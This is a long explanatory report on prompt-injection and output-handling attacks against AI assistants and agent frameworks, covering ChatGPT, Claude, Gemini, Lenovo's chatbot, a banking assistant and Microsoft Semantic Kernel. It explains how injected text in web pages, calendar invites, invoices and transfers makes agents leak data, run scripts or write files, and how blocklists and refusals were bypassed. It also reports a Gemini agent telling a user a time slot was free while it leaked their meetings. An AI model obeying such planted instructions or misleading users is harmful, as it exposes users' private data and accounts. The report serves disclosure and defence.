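Radware reported ZombieAgent on 26 September 2025 through Bugcrowd, which handles vulnerability reports for OpenAI. Bugcrowd reproduced the attack within four days, and OpenAI fixed it on 16 December. SecurityBrief US's *'ZombieAgent' flaw exposes blind spots in ChatGPT AI* (2026) reported Radware's disclosure on 8 January.

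Later that month OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) set out a different rule. OpenAI runs a crawler that records public web addresses and has no access to users' conversations or accounts. ChatGPT may open an address automatically only if the crawler has already recorded that exact address. Otherwise ChatGPT looks for another source or warns the user that the link may contain information from the conversation. OpenAI decided against a list of trusted sites because many reputable sites redirect visitors elsewhere, and a strict list would produce so many warnings that people would stop reading them.

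The post does not mention ZombieAgent, but the news aggregator Particle.news connects the two in *Radware's 'ZombieAgent' Bypasses ChatGPT Fixes, Forcing New OpenAI Restrictions*. It reports that OpenAI responded to Radware by barring the agent from opening links found in emails unless a public index contained them. This would stop the attack as Radware ran it, provided the crawler had never visited the prepared addresses.

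A patient attacker might get round that too. If someone published 37 ordinary pages and the crawler recorded them, each address would count as public, and a choice among them would convey as much information as before. OpenAI's post does not discuss this possibility. It reasons soundly that an address known independently of a conversation is unlikely to contain the user's secrets, but this does not address what the choice of address can reveal. The company may have other limits that would catch such a sequence of visits. OpenAI describes the wider mechanism, Safe Url, as detecting when information learned in a conversation would reach a third party, and says that it covers searches as well as page visits in Deep Research. *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, on security researcher Johann Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, concludes that the problem is not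 solved but that attacks have become more complex.

### The same channel in Claude

Anthropic, which makes Claude, had adopted a similar restriction in September 2025. Claude's tool for reading web pages could not open addresses that Claude had composed, but it could open addresses supplied by the user, returned by a web search, or linked from pages it had already read. Anthropic warned in its documentation that some risk remained.

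In July 2026 Ayush Paul showed that Claude's permission to follow links could be used to leak a user's personal details. He built a website for a fictitious coffee shop that told visiting AI assistants to identify their user before continuing. They had to spell out the information by following links through an alphabetical directory, one letter at a time. Claude spelled out the user's name, home city and employer, which it knew from its memory of past conversations. The site showed these instructions only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude, so a person checking the page would not have seen them.

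According to Willison (2026), Anthropic said it had already found the problem internally and paid Paul no reward. It has since stopped the tool from following links on the pages it reads. In *The Read-Only Lie*, the blogger dyb objects that the fix closed one channel but left the cause in place, because any request for a page sends information out. That is correct in principle, but the attacker has lost the easiest way to give Claude a choice of pages to request, and would now have to get many of their own pages into its search results.

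### How often models comply

Radware and Paul each wrote their text for one product, and Radware describes revising its email until the attack worked. Their success is therefore weak evidence of how often a ready-made attack would work on an arbitrary model. In *Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration*, Rall, Bauer and colleagues (2025) tested this on more than two dozen models.

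Researchers built an agent with access to a fictional company's documents, including a secret about Project Alpha, and a tool for retrieving web pages. They asked it to summarise a blog post. The post contained instructions, in white text on a white background, to look up the secret, put it into a web address and open that address. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the secret reached their server.

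They wrapped this request in 89 templates, many taken from known attacks. They tried each template once in its original form and once with each of eleven alterations, such as a paraphrase, a Hindi translation or an encoding, for a total of 1,068 attempts per model. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Maker | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | xAI | 72.4% |
| Mercury | Inception | 29.1% |
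| Qwen3 235B | Alibaba | 28.3% |
| Llama 4 Scout | Meta | 14.8% |
| Qwen3 32B | Alibaba | 8.2% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Anthropic | 6.0% |
| Hermes 4 70B | Nous Research | 6.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Google | 1.4% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | OpenAI | 1.2% |
| Hermes 4 405B | Nous Research | 0.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Anthropic | 0.0% |
| GPT-5 nano | OpenAI | 0.0% |

Larger models were not consistently safer. The larger Hermes model resisted almost every attack while the smaller one did not, but among the Qwen models, attacks succeeded more than three times as often against the larger one. Rall and colleagues attribute the resistance of OpenAI's models to training them to prioritize the operator's instructions over text returned by a tool. That is plausible, but their experiment did not isolate the effect of training.

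The unaltered templates worked best, succeeding in more than 12% of attempts across all models. Heavier disguises made the instructions harder for the models to follow, and no model decoded a request written in binary. An attacker might still want a disguise to get past a filter, but the agent in this experiment had no filter. Several of the most effective templates had been public since 2023.

The percentages are a poor guide to the risk in a finished product because they could overstate or understate it. They could overstate it because the researchers sent the agent straight to the malicious page, whereas a real attacker would first have to get it there, and because commercial products add safeguards that this agent lacked. They could understate it because the researchers tried each version of the attack only once and did not adapt the wording when a model refused. Deep Research also refused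 Radware's blunt early requests but complied after several rounds of revision. A score of zero against a fixed set of attacks therefore does not mean that a model would resist a persistent attacker. The ranking is also out of date, since makers have released newer models.

### Gemini: a calendar entry that the attacker could read

The attacks on ChatGPT and Claude's page reader all sent a request to the attacker's server. An attack on Google's assistant, Gemini, instead kept the data inside Google Calendar. The security company Miggo discovered the attack, and The Hacker News (2026) reported the details in January.

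The attacker sends the victim a calendar invitation with instructions in its description. The victim does not have to open it. When the user asks Gemini about their schedule, such as whether they have any meetings on Tuesday, Gemini reads the calendar entries in full, including the instructions. These tell Gemini to summarise the user's meetings for a certain day, create a new event and put the summary in its description. Android Authority reported that in Miggo's test, Gemini then told the user only that the time slot was free.

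The attacker could see the new event under many companies' calendar settings, and could therefore read details of meetings the victim had marked as private. If only the victim had been able to see the event, Gemini would have created it without leaking anything.

Google Calendar's privacy controls worked as designed. They kept the attacker from reading the private meetings but let Gemini read them, because Gemini was acting for their owner. Gemini then copied the contents into an event that more people could see, and the original restrictions did not apply to the copy. Checking web addresses would not have helped, because the attack used none, and the output contained nothing malformed to escape or reject. Creating an event with a description is a normal use of the tool, so this was a failure of output handling in the broad sense, as in the helpdesk refund example.

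The instructions, like EchoLeak's, were hard to detect because people do ask assistants to summarise a day's meetings and create events. Miggo told SecurityWeek, in *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini*, that the text could pass for a user's request and became harmful only when Gemini carried it out with the tool's permissions. An approval prompt showing the new event's description and who could see it would have exposed the attack to any user who read it.

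Google confirmed the vulnerability and had mitigated it by the time SiliconANGLE's *Indirect prompt injection in Google Gemini enabled unauthorized access to meeting data* (2026) covered Miggo's report on 19 January. The Hacker News also reported that the security company Praetorian got assistants to write their confidential standing instructions into form fields. Praetorian argued that any field, log or file an assistant can write to may leak data, however carefully the developer has secured the chat window.

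### Claude: an upload to the vendor's own service

Claude can write and run programs in a sandbox, an isolated environment on Anthropic's servers. These programs can connect only to destinations on an allowlist, so they cannot send data directly to an attacker's server. The list includes software package sites and Anthropic's developer API, which accepts data from anyone with an account.

*Three Vulnerabilities, One Click* (Luz, 2026) explains how researchers at the security company Oasis used that interface to take private conversations out of Claude, in an attack they called Claudy Day. The attacker opens a developer account, which can be on the free tier, and obtains an API key, the password programs use to identify the account. The injected instructions contain this key. Claude searches the user's past conversations for something sensitive, saves it as a file in the sandbox and uploads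 it with the attacker's key, so Anthropic's server stores the file in the attacker's account.

The researchers first tried to send the stolen text as an ordinary prompt charged to the attacker's account, but Anthropic does not show account holders the prompts sent with their keys. They then used the Files API, a storage service on the same interface. Account holders cannot download files they have uploaded, but the attacker can start a new conversation with Claude and ask it to repeat the file's contents. The service accepts files of up to 500 megabytes, so a single upload could carry a whole archive of conversations, whereas ZombieAgent would need a separate request for each character.

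Claude's training was also an obstacle, since Claude declines to open web addresses that look like attempts to steal data. The researchers presented the upload as a programming lesson in which the key was a dummy and the transfer would fail, so Claude had no obvious reason to refuse. The network restriction was the safeguard that mattered, and it allowed the transfer because it checked which server the program contacted, not whose account would receive the file.

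#### Getting the instructions to Claude

Like the Copilot page in SearchLeak, Claude's website accepted a link that filled in the user's prompt. The researchers found that text inside certain HTML tags in the link did not appear in the prompt box, although Claude received it. The victim might see a harmless request to summarise the news while the hidden text contained the attacker's instructions. Copilot had acted as soon as the page opened, but Claude required the victim to press Enter. The hidden text then became visible in the conversation, but Claude might already have acted on it.

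To get people to open the link, the researchers used a flaw in claude.com that forwarded visitors to any address named in a link. Google requires the address shown in an ad to match the site the ad links to. A link that began at claude.com met this requirement, so the attacker could place an ad that looked like the genuine search result for Claude but sent people to the prepared prompt. Google's ad tools would also let the attacker target particular professions or a list of known email addresses.

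#### A channel reported more than once

Before Oasis found the upload route, Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* had described how injected instructions could send a user's data to another account through the Files API. The route requires network access in the sandbox, which Anthropic enabled by default for certain plans, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude AI APIs Can Be Abused for Data Exfiltration*. After Rehberger's report, Anthropic accepted that researchers should report such findings as security vulnerabilities and advised users to monitor Claude's access or disable it, according to TechRadar's *Claude can be tricked into sending your private company data to hackers*. In January 2026, the security company PromptArmor used the same route to take files from Claude Cowork, another Anthropic product, as Willison noted at the time.

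Anthropic fixed the hidden-text flaw in links before Oasis published its findings in March. *Claudy Day* (Luz, 2026), a summary that Oasis updated on 27 May, still describes the upload route and the forwarding fault as "currently being addressed". Removing Anthropic's interface from the allowlist would close the upload route but break programs that use the interface legitimately. A narrower fix would accept uploads from the sandbox only into the signed-in user's account.

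## Web chatbots: replies that run as script in another person's browser

When Copilot's replies leaked email, the browser only had to fetch an image. But web pages can also contain programs, usually in JavaScript, which the browser runs as it displays the page. If a chatbot's page inserts the model's reply as HTML without checking it, an attacker who controls part of the reply may be able to run a program in the browser of anyone who reads it.

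### How cross-site scripting works

Suppose an online shop copies each customer's review into its page exactly as typed. One customer submits a script instead of a review. Every later visitor's browser receives that script as part of the shop's page and runs it along with the shop's own code. According to *Cross-site scripting (XSS)* on MDN, a reference site for web developers, all such attacks depend on a site accepting text that an attacker could have written and putting it in a page without making sure that it cannot run.

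The injected script can do anything the site's own code can do, including reading the page, changing it and sending requests as the visitor. It can often also steal the session cookie, which the browser sends with each request to show that the visitor has logged in. An attacker who copies the cookie into another browser can usually use the visitor's account without a password.

The main defence is escaping. A less-than sign begins a tag in HTML, but if the site replaces it with `&lt;`, the browser displays the sign instead of starting a tag. Modern web frameworks, the libraries programmers use to build pages, do this automatically. OWASP's *Cross Site Scripting Prevention Cheat Sheet* credits them with reducing the number of these bugs, but warns that they let programmers bypass the protection. In React, a popular framework, the bypass is called `dangerouslySetInnerHTML`.

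Models format their replies in Markdown, which would look like stray punctuation as plain text, so a chatbot's page converts it to HTML and inserts the result as markup. *Best practices to render streamed LLM responses* (Chrome for Developers, 2025) warns that if the converter lets HTML through, it will also let through a script that someone has told the model to write. A site may therefore escape a tag that a customer types but run the same tag when the model repeats it. Penetration testers at cirosec (2026) say they frequently find chatbots that convert Markdown without sanitising it, though they give no count.

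### Quarkslab: from a chat message to an administrator's account

The security company Quarkslab published one of the fullest accounts of such an attack in June 2026. A client had hired it to attack a live system, and its testers went from an ordinary user's account to an administrator's. To protect the client, they demonstrated the attack on a reconstruction, a fictional medical assistant called FailMed AI. The reconstruction used a different model because the original was no longer available.

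The system did not limit how many prompts a user could send, so the testers ran a prepared set through Spikee, a tool for testing prompt injection. The chatbot would include an image in its reply if a user told it to. An attacker could use this to leak a patient's medical details in the image's address, but only if the patient submitted the attacker's prompt. The testers then asked the chatbot a yes-or-no question about their health and told it to end its answer with a piece of HTML containing a script. The script ran, but only in their own conversation, so it could steal only their own cookie.

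They could reach other people because each conversation had a predictable web address. The site had no button for sharing conversations, but the server never checked whether the person requesting one owned it. The complete attack went as follows:

1. The attacker asks the chatbot a question and tells it to add the HTML to its answer.
2. The model copies the HTML into its reply, which the application saves.
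3. The attacker sends the conversation's address to an administrator, who opens it while logged in.
4. The page inserts the saved reply as HTML, and the administrator's browser runs the script. The site has no adequate content security policy to block it.
5. The script reads the administrator's session cookie and sends it to the attacker, who uses it to take over the account.

The fifth step worked because the site had not marked the cookie HttpOnly, a setting that stops scripts from reading it. Only the second step needed the model, which only had to copy a short string. Presumably the page escaped users' own messages, since otherwise the attacker could have put the script directly in a message. The other weaknesses were ordinary web bugs. The missing ownership check was serious even without a script, because it let users read one another's conversations.

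This was direct injection, since the attacker typed the prompt. Quarkslab reports that a single click by an administrator let the attacker take over the client's platform. This demonstrates the harm on a real system, but only in an authorised test. Outsiders cannot check the details because the client is anonymous.

### Lenovo: a reply that waits for a support agent

Lenovo's support chatbot, Lena, ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 and could transfer customers to a human agent, whose job included reading the conversation. An attacker therefore didn't have to persuade the victim to open a link, as the Quarkslab attacker had to do with an administrator. Cybernews' *Lenovo “Lena” AI Chatbot Exploited via XSS Prompt Injection* (2025) describes how the outlet's researchers attacked Lena with one prompt of about 400 characters.

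The prompt began with a question about a laptop's specifications. It then told Lena to write the answer in several formats, including HTML, and to finish with an image that did not exist. The image tag contained a short script that the browser would run when the image failed to load, sending the session cookies to the researchers' server. The prompt ended by insisting that the customer needed the image to make a decision.

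Lena wrote the reply as instructed, and Lenovo's server saved it in the conversation history. The script first ran in the attacker's own browser, which gained the attacker nothing. The attacker could then ask for a human agent. When the agent opened the conversation, the agent's browser would load the same reply, fail to find the image and send the agent's cookies to the attacker. According to Cybernews, the attacker could use those cookies to log in to the support system as the agent and perhaps read other customers' chats.

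This too was direct injection. The accounts differ on how much harm the researchers demonstrated. TechRadar's *Lenovo's Lena AI chatbot could be turned into a secret hacker* reports that they obtained human agents' cookies and essentially took over their accounts. Cybernews says they captured session cookies and that transferring the chat to an agent would expose the agent's cookies too, but it describes logging in as an agent only as a possibility. It also suggests that an attacker might be able to run system commands and install backdoors. This part is speculation, because the researchers did not try it and a script in a web page normally cannot do it without another flaw in the browser or the support system.

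According to Adversa AI's *Lenovo AI Chatbot Incident*, the researchers reported the flaw on 22 July 2025, Lenovo acknowledged it on 6 August, and a fix was in place by 18 August. CPO Magazine's *Researchers Able to Abuse Lenovo’s “People-Pleasing” AI Chatbot* says it is unclear whether criminals had exploited the flaw before then.

### Why the delay matters

In both the Quarkslab and Lenovo attacks, the application saved the model's reply, and it was later read by an agent who could open many conversations, whereas the attacker, as a customer, could see only one. The saved reply stays dangerous even if the company switches to a model that refuses such requests, because the script is already in the history.

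The delay also makes the flaw easy to underestimate. A tester who looks only at the customer's chat window will see a customer attacking their own browser. Many companies consider this kind of attack, called self-XSS, too minor to reward. The support agent's screen may be a separate program, built by another team or supplier, that the tester cannot open.

Willing (2025), in *Eurostar’s Chatbot Goes Off the Rails, Security Firm Finds*, reports that Ross Donald of Pen Test Partners got Eurostar's chatbot to return HTML of his choice. Eurostar had told the model to answer in HTML so that its answers could link to help pages, and the chat window displayed them unsanitised. Donald showed only that he could run script in his own browser (self-XSS). The server also accepted made-up conversation identifiers, which he considered a clear path to replaying one user's script in another user's chat, but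 he did not test this. A developer of the testing tool Promptfoo, who blogs as mldangelo, objected that most of the report described no vulnerability, since Donald had not reached anyone else's data or session. The developer accepted that the HTML bug was real but rated it as low severity, and said it would be serious if the script ran on a support agent's screen.

He is right about what Donald demonstrated. But only the company knows who reads its saved chats, so a company that waits for such proof may be relying on the tester's limited access. Lenovo's agents read its saved chats. It is not public whether Eurostar's staff did the same, and Eurostar has since fixed the flaws.

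### A bank payment that carries the script

The attackers in the Quarkslab and Lenovo cases had to use the chatbot themselves. Positive Security's *Banking AI XSS* (2026) describes an indirect version, in which the attacker only has to send the victim money.

The researchers were trying out the AI assistant at their own business bank, which can look up transactions and add payees. They asked it to add a payee whose name was an HTML tag, and the browser rendered the tag in the reply. Something blocked the best-known way of attaching a script to an image, but a less common one ran within two minutes. At first this was self-XSS, meaning they could only run the script in their own browser, so they looked for places where a stranger could leave text for the assistant to read.

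One was a PDF invoice in which they hid the script as white text on a white background, with a note asking the reader to verify the payee's unusual name. When a customer uploaded the PDF and asked the assistant to add the payee, the assistant repeated the name in its reply and the script ran. A note addressed openly to the bank's AI was more likely to trigger its safeguards.

The other was the reference line of a bank transfer. European transfers limit the reference to 140 characters and forbid angle brackets, so it cannot normally contain an HTML tag. The researchers replaced the forbidden characters with abbreviations, split the text between two one-cent transfers, and included an instruction to join the parts and decode them. If the customer then asked for the month's transactions, the model could rebuild the script and write it into its reply. The model thereby undid a restriction that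 would have protected an ordinary web page, whereas in Quarkslab's attack it only copied a string.

The evidence for the transfer attack is weaker than for the invoice. The researchers did not want to send many suspicious payments through a live banking system, so in their recorded demonstration they also put some of the instructions in the customer's prompt. They attacked only their own account, and their script only retrieved the user's email address. The site had no content security policy, and the researchers say that only multi-factor authentication still stood in the way of emptying an account.

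The bank first classified the flaw as affecting only the user's own session, but changed its mind after the researchers explained the other routes. It fixed the flaw on 15 July 2026, two days after they reported it.

Shop chatbots can pick up strangers' text in much the same way. In *When AI Meets the Web*, Kaya, Landerer and colleagues (2025) studied 17 chatbot plugins used by more than 10,000 websites. Fifteen could collect a site's pages as reference material for the chatbot, without separating the owner's text from visitors' comments and reviews. About 13% of the online shops in a random sample had already exposed their chatbots to such third-party text. The study measured injection but did not examine how the sites displayed replies, so it cannot show how many sites would run a script from a review.

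### Escaping, sanitising and a second layer

The simplest remedy is to display the reply as plain text. In JavaScript, a programmer can do this by assigning the reply to an ordinary element's `textContent` property, which never creates tags. The bank now HTML-encodes the assistant's replies, which is a close equivalent.

If the application puts parts of a reply elsewhere, each place needs its own treatment, because browsers read each by different rules. OWASP distinguishes these cases:

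- **Between tags:** Encode the characters that have a special meaning in HTML, such as the less-than sign.
- **In an attribute, such as an image's title:** Put the value in quotation marks and encode any quotation marks inside it. This does not protect an attribute that holds a script, because the browser decodes the value before running it.
- **In a link's address:** Check the kind of address as well as encoding it. A browser can treat an address that begins with `javascript:` as a program, and HTML encoding does not change that.
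- **Inside a script:** Insert the text only as a quoted string, with an encoder made for that purpose, and never as code.

The same reasoning applies outside the browser. PentesterLab (2026) describes an attack in which instructions in a spreadsheet made a command-line assistant write a hidden control code. The Mac's Terminal interpreted the code and sent stolen data in a network request. HTML escaping would not have removed the code, because terminal control codes are not HTML.

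Chatbots that need formatting cannot escape everything, so they need a sanitiser such as DOMPurify, which keeps permitted tags and removes dangerous ones. It should run on the final HTML, immediately before the page displays it, because OWASP warns that changing the text after sanitising can undo the protection. The sample code from Chrome for Developers is questionable because it checks the model's text before converting the Markdown. A dangerous link in Markdown is not yet HTML then, so the sanitiser could miss it, and safety would depend on the converter. The guide is right, though, that a page displaying a reply as it arrives, as Copilot's did, must check all the text received so far, not just the newest fragment.

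Every screen that shows the reply needs this protection, including the support agent's. Cybernews also advises companies to sanitise content before storing it. That can help, but it may not be clear when a reply is saved whether it will later appear in a web page, an email or a terminal.

As a second layer, a strict content security policy can block scripts embedded in the page's HTML and limit which servers the page may contact, so it might have stopped the script in any of these attacks even though the page had failed to escape it. OWASP advises against relying on such a policy as the main defence because it is easy to misconfigure, and Copilot's policy failed when trusted services relayed the data. Marking the session cookie HttpOnly would have kept the script from reading it, but the script could still have acted as the victim while the page was open.

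Escaping or sanitising replies correctly on every page stops them from running as script. This works however cleverly the attacker words the prompt, because the browser treats an escaped tag as text. But the attacker can still influence what the reply says, for example by making it give a false phone number. A sanitiser that permits images may also let data leak through an image's address. Escaping for a web page does not protect a server that runs the model's output as code.

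As with the helpdesk's refunds, escaping doesn't limit what a chatbot can do with its tools, so the bank's assistant can still add payees. Positive Security cites a June 2026 report by the journalist Brian Krebs that hackers had used Meta's AI support bot to seize Instagram accounts. The researchers note that in such cases an attacker may be able to simply ask the bot to send another user's password-reset link to a different email address.

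## Microsoft Semantic Kernel: model output that is run as program code

A script in a chatbot's reply runs in the reader's browser, but if the server behind an agent runs model output as code, the attacker gains control of the server, including its files, its passwords and any other customers' data it can reach. *When prompts become shells*, published by Microsoft in May 2026, describes two flaws that allowed this in Semantic Kernel, the company's open-source framework for building agents. One let a hotel search run a program on the agent's computer, and the other let the agent save a file where Windows would later run it.

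### From a sentence to a function call

An agent framework handles the model's tool calls. The developer writes an ordinary function, and the framework sends the model the function's name and a description of its arguments. When a user types "Find hotels in Paris", the model outputs a call to `search_hotels` with the city set to "Paris", and the framework runs the function.

The framework can check that the city is text, but program code is also text, so the risk depends on how the function uses the argument. If the function only compares the argument with a list of cities, code will match nothing and do no harm. If it evaluates the argument as code, anyone who can influence the model can choose what code runs. If it treats the argument as a file path, they can choose where it reads or writes.

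Microsoft blames the framework and tools for trusting the model's output, and argues that the model is not at fault because its job is to turn language into function calls. This is a fair account of both flaws, which programmers fixed without changing any model.

### A hotel search that ran a program

The researchers built a hotel-finding agent with the Python version of Semantic Kernel. The agent stored its hotels in the In-Memory Vector Store, which holds records in the computer's memory instead of a separate database. For each search, a filter first discarded hotels outside the requested city. The store then ranked the remaining records by how closely their meaning matched the request, much as Copilot chooses which emails to retrieve.

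The filter contained the flaw that the public catalogue of vulnerabilities lists as CVE-2026-26030. For a search in Paris, the framework wrote this line of Python:

`lambda x: x.city == 'Paris'`

A lambda is a small unnamed function, and this one checks whether a record's city is Paris. The framework built it by pasting the model's argument between two quotation marks, then passed the line to `eval()`, a Python function that runs text as code.

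Even a harmless search could break this. The name of the Italian city L'Aquila contains an apostrophe, which Python would read as the closing quotation mark, and the remaining letters would not be valid code. An attacker supplies a "city" whose remaining text is valid code. This works like SQL injection, except that the text passes through a model first. The researchers prompted the agent to search for hotels with a particular string as the city. The model passed the string to the framework, which ran it.

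The developer of such an agent doesn't have to write a filter, because in Microsoft's source code the function that creates a search tool adds one by default for every argument except the query. Each kind of store interprets the filter differently, for example by translating it for a database. The in-memory store has no database behind it, which is presumably why it ran the Python directly.

An older design kept the value separate from the code by having the developer pass the field and the value as two arguments, much as in a parameterised query. In June 2025 Microsoft (2025) announced lambda filters as a more expressive replacement. A lambda is convenient and safe when a programmer writes all of it, but here the framework wrote the lambda and included text from the model in it.

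#### Three checks, and how the researchers passed them

Semantic Kernel's developers had foreseen that someone might put code into a filter. Before running a filter, the store converted it into a syntax tree, which represents a program's structure. It accepted only a lambda, so nobody could add separate statements such as an import. It also rejected the filter if the tree contained a name from a list of dangerous ones, such as `exec` or `open`. Finally, it ran the lambda without Python's built-in functions, to limit what code that had passed the other checks could do.

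The researchers wrote their whole attack as one expression inside the lambda, so it had the required form. It used names that weren't on the blocklist, including the one for running a system command. Removing the built-in functions didn't stop the attack, because it didn't need them. Python records how its data types are related, and code can follow those relations from a simple value to powerful parts of the language. The researchers started from a tuple, one of Python's basic data types, and reached a component that loads other modules. They used it to open the Windows calculator, a common and harmless way to show that an attacker could have run anything.

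They also found that the check recognised an attribute written after a dot but ignored the same attribute written in square brackets, although they had not needed this gap. Copilot's link filter had a similar gap, which EchoLeak exploited. Microsoft concludes that blocklists are fragile in a language as flexible as Python, because a programmer can usually write a forbidden operation another way.

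The demonstration shows that a prompt could take over the computer running an agent, but Microsoft gives no success rate and tested an agent its own researchers had built. An application was vulnerable only if an attacker could influence the agent's input and the agent used the in-memory store for its search tool with the default settings. The researchers used direct injection, and even that could let a customer of a hotel website take control of its server. If the agent also read web pages or email, a stranger could plant the same instructions there.

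#### The repair

The repaired store uses allowlists to limit which constructs a filter may contain, such as comparisons, arithmetic and fixed values, and which functions it may call. The only bare name it accepts is the lambda's own parameter, `x` in the hotel example. It also still blocks the attributes that let code move from one data type to another.

Miggo, which examined the final code change, mentions only this list of blocked attributes. The developers probably made the repair in stages. Release notes collected by NewReleases show that version 1.39.2 had already "inversed the filter logic" of the in-memory store, which may mean that it replaced a blocklist with an allowlist. Microsoft tells users to install version 1.39.4.

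Microsoft's description of the repair does not mention escaping quotation marks in the model's argument. If the framework still inserts the argument unescaped, an attacker may be able to alter the filter without running a program. A filter that matches every record needs only a comparison, which the allowlist permits. This would hardly matter for a list of hotels, but it would be serious if the filter were meant to stop customers from seeing each other's records.

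Spring AI, a Java framework, had this weakness. SecureLayer7 (2026) found that it inserted filter values into database queries without escaping quotation marks, so an attacker could bypass access controls that relied on the filter. Spring AI's developers released fixes on 17 March. On 27 April, Spring's *CVE-2026-40967* (2026) disclosed more missing escapes in the same part of the framework, which needed another update. These reports concern values typed by users, but a value chosen by a model would reach the query in the same form. For simple filters, a store can avoid the problem by comparing each record with the value directly, so the value never becomes part of any code.

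### A file saved outside the sandbox

The other Semantic Kernel flaw, CVE-2026-25592, was in the version for .NET, Microsoft's platform for building applications. A plugin let an agent run Python in a sandbox on Microsoft's cloud, away from the computer that hosted the agent. The developer's program could use two helper functions to move files in and out of the sandbox. These functions ran on the host computer because they had to read and write files on its disk.

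A programmer had accidentally marked the download function with a label that offers a function to the model as a tool. The model could therefore call it and choose the path where it would save a file. The function did not check the path. An attack had three stages:

1. Injected instructions make the model write a malicious script inside the sandbox, where it can do no harm to the host.
2. The model calls the download function and gives a path in the host's Startup folder, which holds programs that Windows runs when a user signs in.
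3. The next time someone signs in, Windows runs the script outside the sandbox.

The attack used a file-transfer function that the developers had exposed to the model by mistake, so it didn't have to break the sandbox's isolation. A blocklist of dangerous names would not have stopped it, because the attacker's path was valid. The plugin needed to check whether the agent was allowed to write to that path.

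An injected prompt could also copy a private file, such as a login key, from the host into the sandbox, because the upload function accepted any host path in both the .NET and Python versions. The attacker would still need a way to get the file out of the sandbox.

Microsoft removed the label, so the model can no longer call the download function. It also added a path check for developers who call the function themselves. Because a path may contain steps that lead out of a permitted folder, the check works out the full path before comparing it with a list of allowed folders. Microsoft describes a similar protection for uploads as opt-in, so upgrading alone may not switch it on.

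For users who could not upgrade at once, the advisory suggested a function invocation filter. Microsoft's *What are Filters?* describes this as code the developer writes that runs each time the framework calls a function, so it can check the path first and refuse the call.

### When Microsoft disclosed and repaired the flaws

PointGuard AI's *Semantic Kernel Lets a Prompt Open a Shell* dates both the advisories and the patches to 7 May 2026, but MITRE's CVE catalogue shows that they came out about three months earlier. MITRE published *Semantic Kernel has an Arbitrary File Write via AI Agent Function Calling* (2026) on 6 February and *Microsoft Semantic Kernel InMemoryVectorStore filter functionality vulnerable to remote code execution* (2026) on 19 February. Both listed a patched version from the start. PointGuard AI seems to have mistaken the date of the researchers' article for that of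 the patches.

| | File writing (CVE-2026-25592) | Search filter (CVE-2026-26030) |
|---|---|---|
| CVE number reserved | 3 February | 9 February |
| Flaw and repair made public | 6 February | 19 February |
| First safe version | .NET 1.71.0 | Python 1.39.4 |
| Full explanation of the attack | May | May |

Lutra Security's *Semantic Kernel has an Arbitrary File Write via AI Agent Function Calling* (2026) preserves the original record, which listed .NET version 1.70.0 as the fix. MITRE's current record, last updated on 18 February, lists 1.71.0, so a company that upgraded only to 1.70.0 may need to upgrade again. Wiz's *CVE-2026-25592* also lists Python versions before 1.39.3 as affected, which fits Microsoft's remark that uploads were unsafe in both the .NET and Python versions.

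Microsoft rates the filter flaw 9.9 on CVSS, the standard severity scale, while MITRE's record lists the maximum of 10. Both give the same properties for the flaw, and the CVSS formula produces 9.9 from them.

In February the US agency CISA recorded no exploitation of either flaw, and in March Microsoft rated exploitation of the filter flaw as unlikely. Both assessments predate May, when the researchers explained the attack and published a vulnerable hotel agent for people to practise on. The delay gave users time to upgrade, but attackers then had much better instructions for targeting anyone who hadn't.

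### Why a warning would not have been enough

The documentation gave developers some reason for caution. Microsoft's *Vector search using Semantic Kernel Vector Store connectors (Preview)* warned that the feature might change before its final release. Another Microsoft page described the in-memory store as useful for prototypes and for cases that need high speed, which a developer could read as approval to use it in a finished product. The clear advice to avoid the store in production came with the advisory, as a workaround for people who could not upgrade.

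The description in the source code explains that the search function turns arguments into filters, but does not warn that a model may choose those arguments or that a store may run the resulting filter as code.

Even a prominent warning against letting a model set filters would have protected few applications. The hotel agent's developer had only asked for a search tool with a city argument. To follow the warning, they would have had to know that the framework built a filter from the city and that this particular store passed filters to `eval()`. They would also have had to give up the feature, since the argument was meant to let the model choose a city.

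Microsoft's first public explanation, its entry of 10 March, had a similar weakness because it described the risk to applications that let users submit filter strings but did not mention models (Microsoft, 2026). The operator of a hotel agent could have read this, noted that customers never submitted filters, and put off the upgrade. The entry also contradicted itself on whether an attacker needed to be logged in.

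### Auto-GPT and Vanna.AI

Applications had been running model output as code for years. Auto-GPT, released in 2023, let a model pursue a goal over many steps and ran the model's Python code in an isolated container. The model also chose the name of the file where the code was saved. Auto-GPT did not check this name, so injected instructions could overwrite one of the program's own files. The new code would then run outside the container the next time someone started Auto-GPT (CVE-2023-37274). The Semantic Kernel plugin had almost the same flaw, since it ran code in a sandbox but did not limit where the model could save a file.

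Vanna.AI, a Python library, let people ask questions about a database in plain English. It also had a language model write code to draw a chart of the answer, and ran that code directly. An attacker could word a question so that the model wrote a different program (CVE-2024-5565). Vanna.AI needed to run the chart code in isolation. Escaping the model's output would not have helped, because the library was meant to run what the model wrote.

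The developers of Auto-GPT and Vanna.AI knew that their products ran model-written code, but nothing about a hotel search suggests that it does, so its developer had no reason to isolate it.

### AutoJack: a command that did not come from the model

In June 2026, Microsoft described AutoJack, an attack on AutoGen Studio, a research prototype for building and testing agents. This attack too let a web page run a program on a developer's computer, but the model did not write the command or pass it on.

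AutoGen Studio can start tool servers that use the Model Context Protocol. The vulnerable version accepted the command for starting a server through a web address on the developer's own computer. If an agent with a browser opened the attacker's page, a script on that page could send any command to this address. Prompt injection could make the agent open the page, but it was not necessary, because the user might have asked it to do so.

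Two safeguards should have stopped the script. AutoGen Studio's login check skipped these addresses because its developers expected the code behind them to do its own checking, but it did not. AutoGen Studio also accepted connections only from pages on the same computer. Microsoft says the agent's browser got past this restriction because it ran on that computer. This explanation is incomplete, since a browser normally reports the site a page came from, wherever the browser runs. The researchers tested the attack in a local demonstration, where a page served from the same machine would have passed the check.

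The developers restored the login check and stopped accepting commands through the address. Microsoft inspected version 0.4.2.2, the current release in Python's public package index, and found that it did not contain the vulnerable connection. It concluded that the flaw affected only people who built AutoGen Studio from the code on GitHub. The German trade site Digital Magazin's *AutoGen Studio* reports that two pre-release builds, 0.4.3.dev1 and 0.4.3.dev2, did contain it, but Microsoft's post does not mention them. Microsoft's claim that the code never shipped in a package may therefore be too strong, though most users would have been safe either way because Python's installer normally skips pre-releases.

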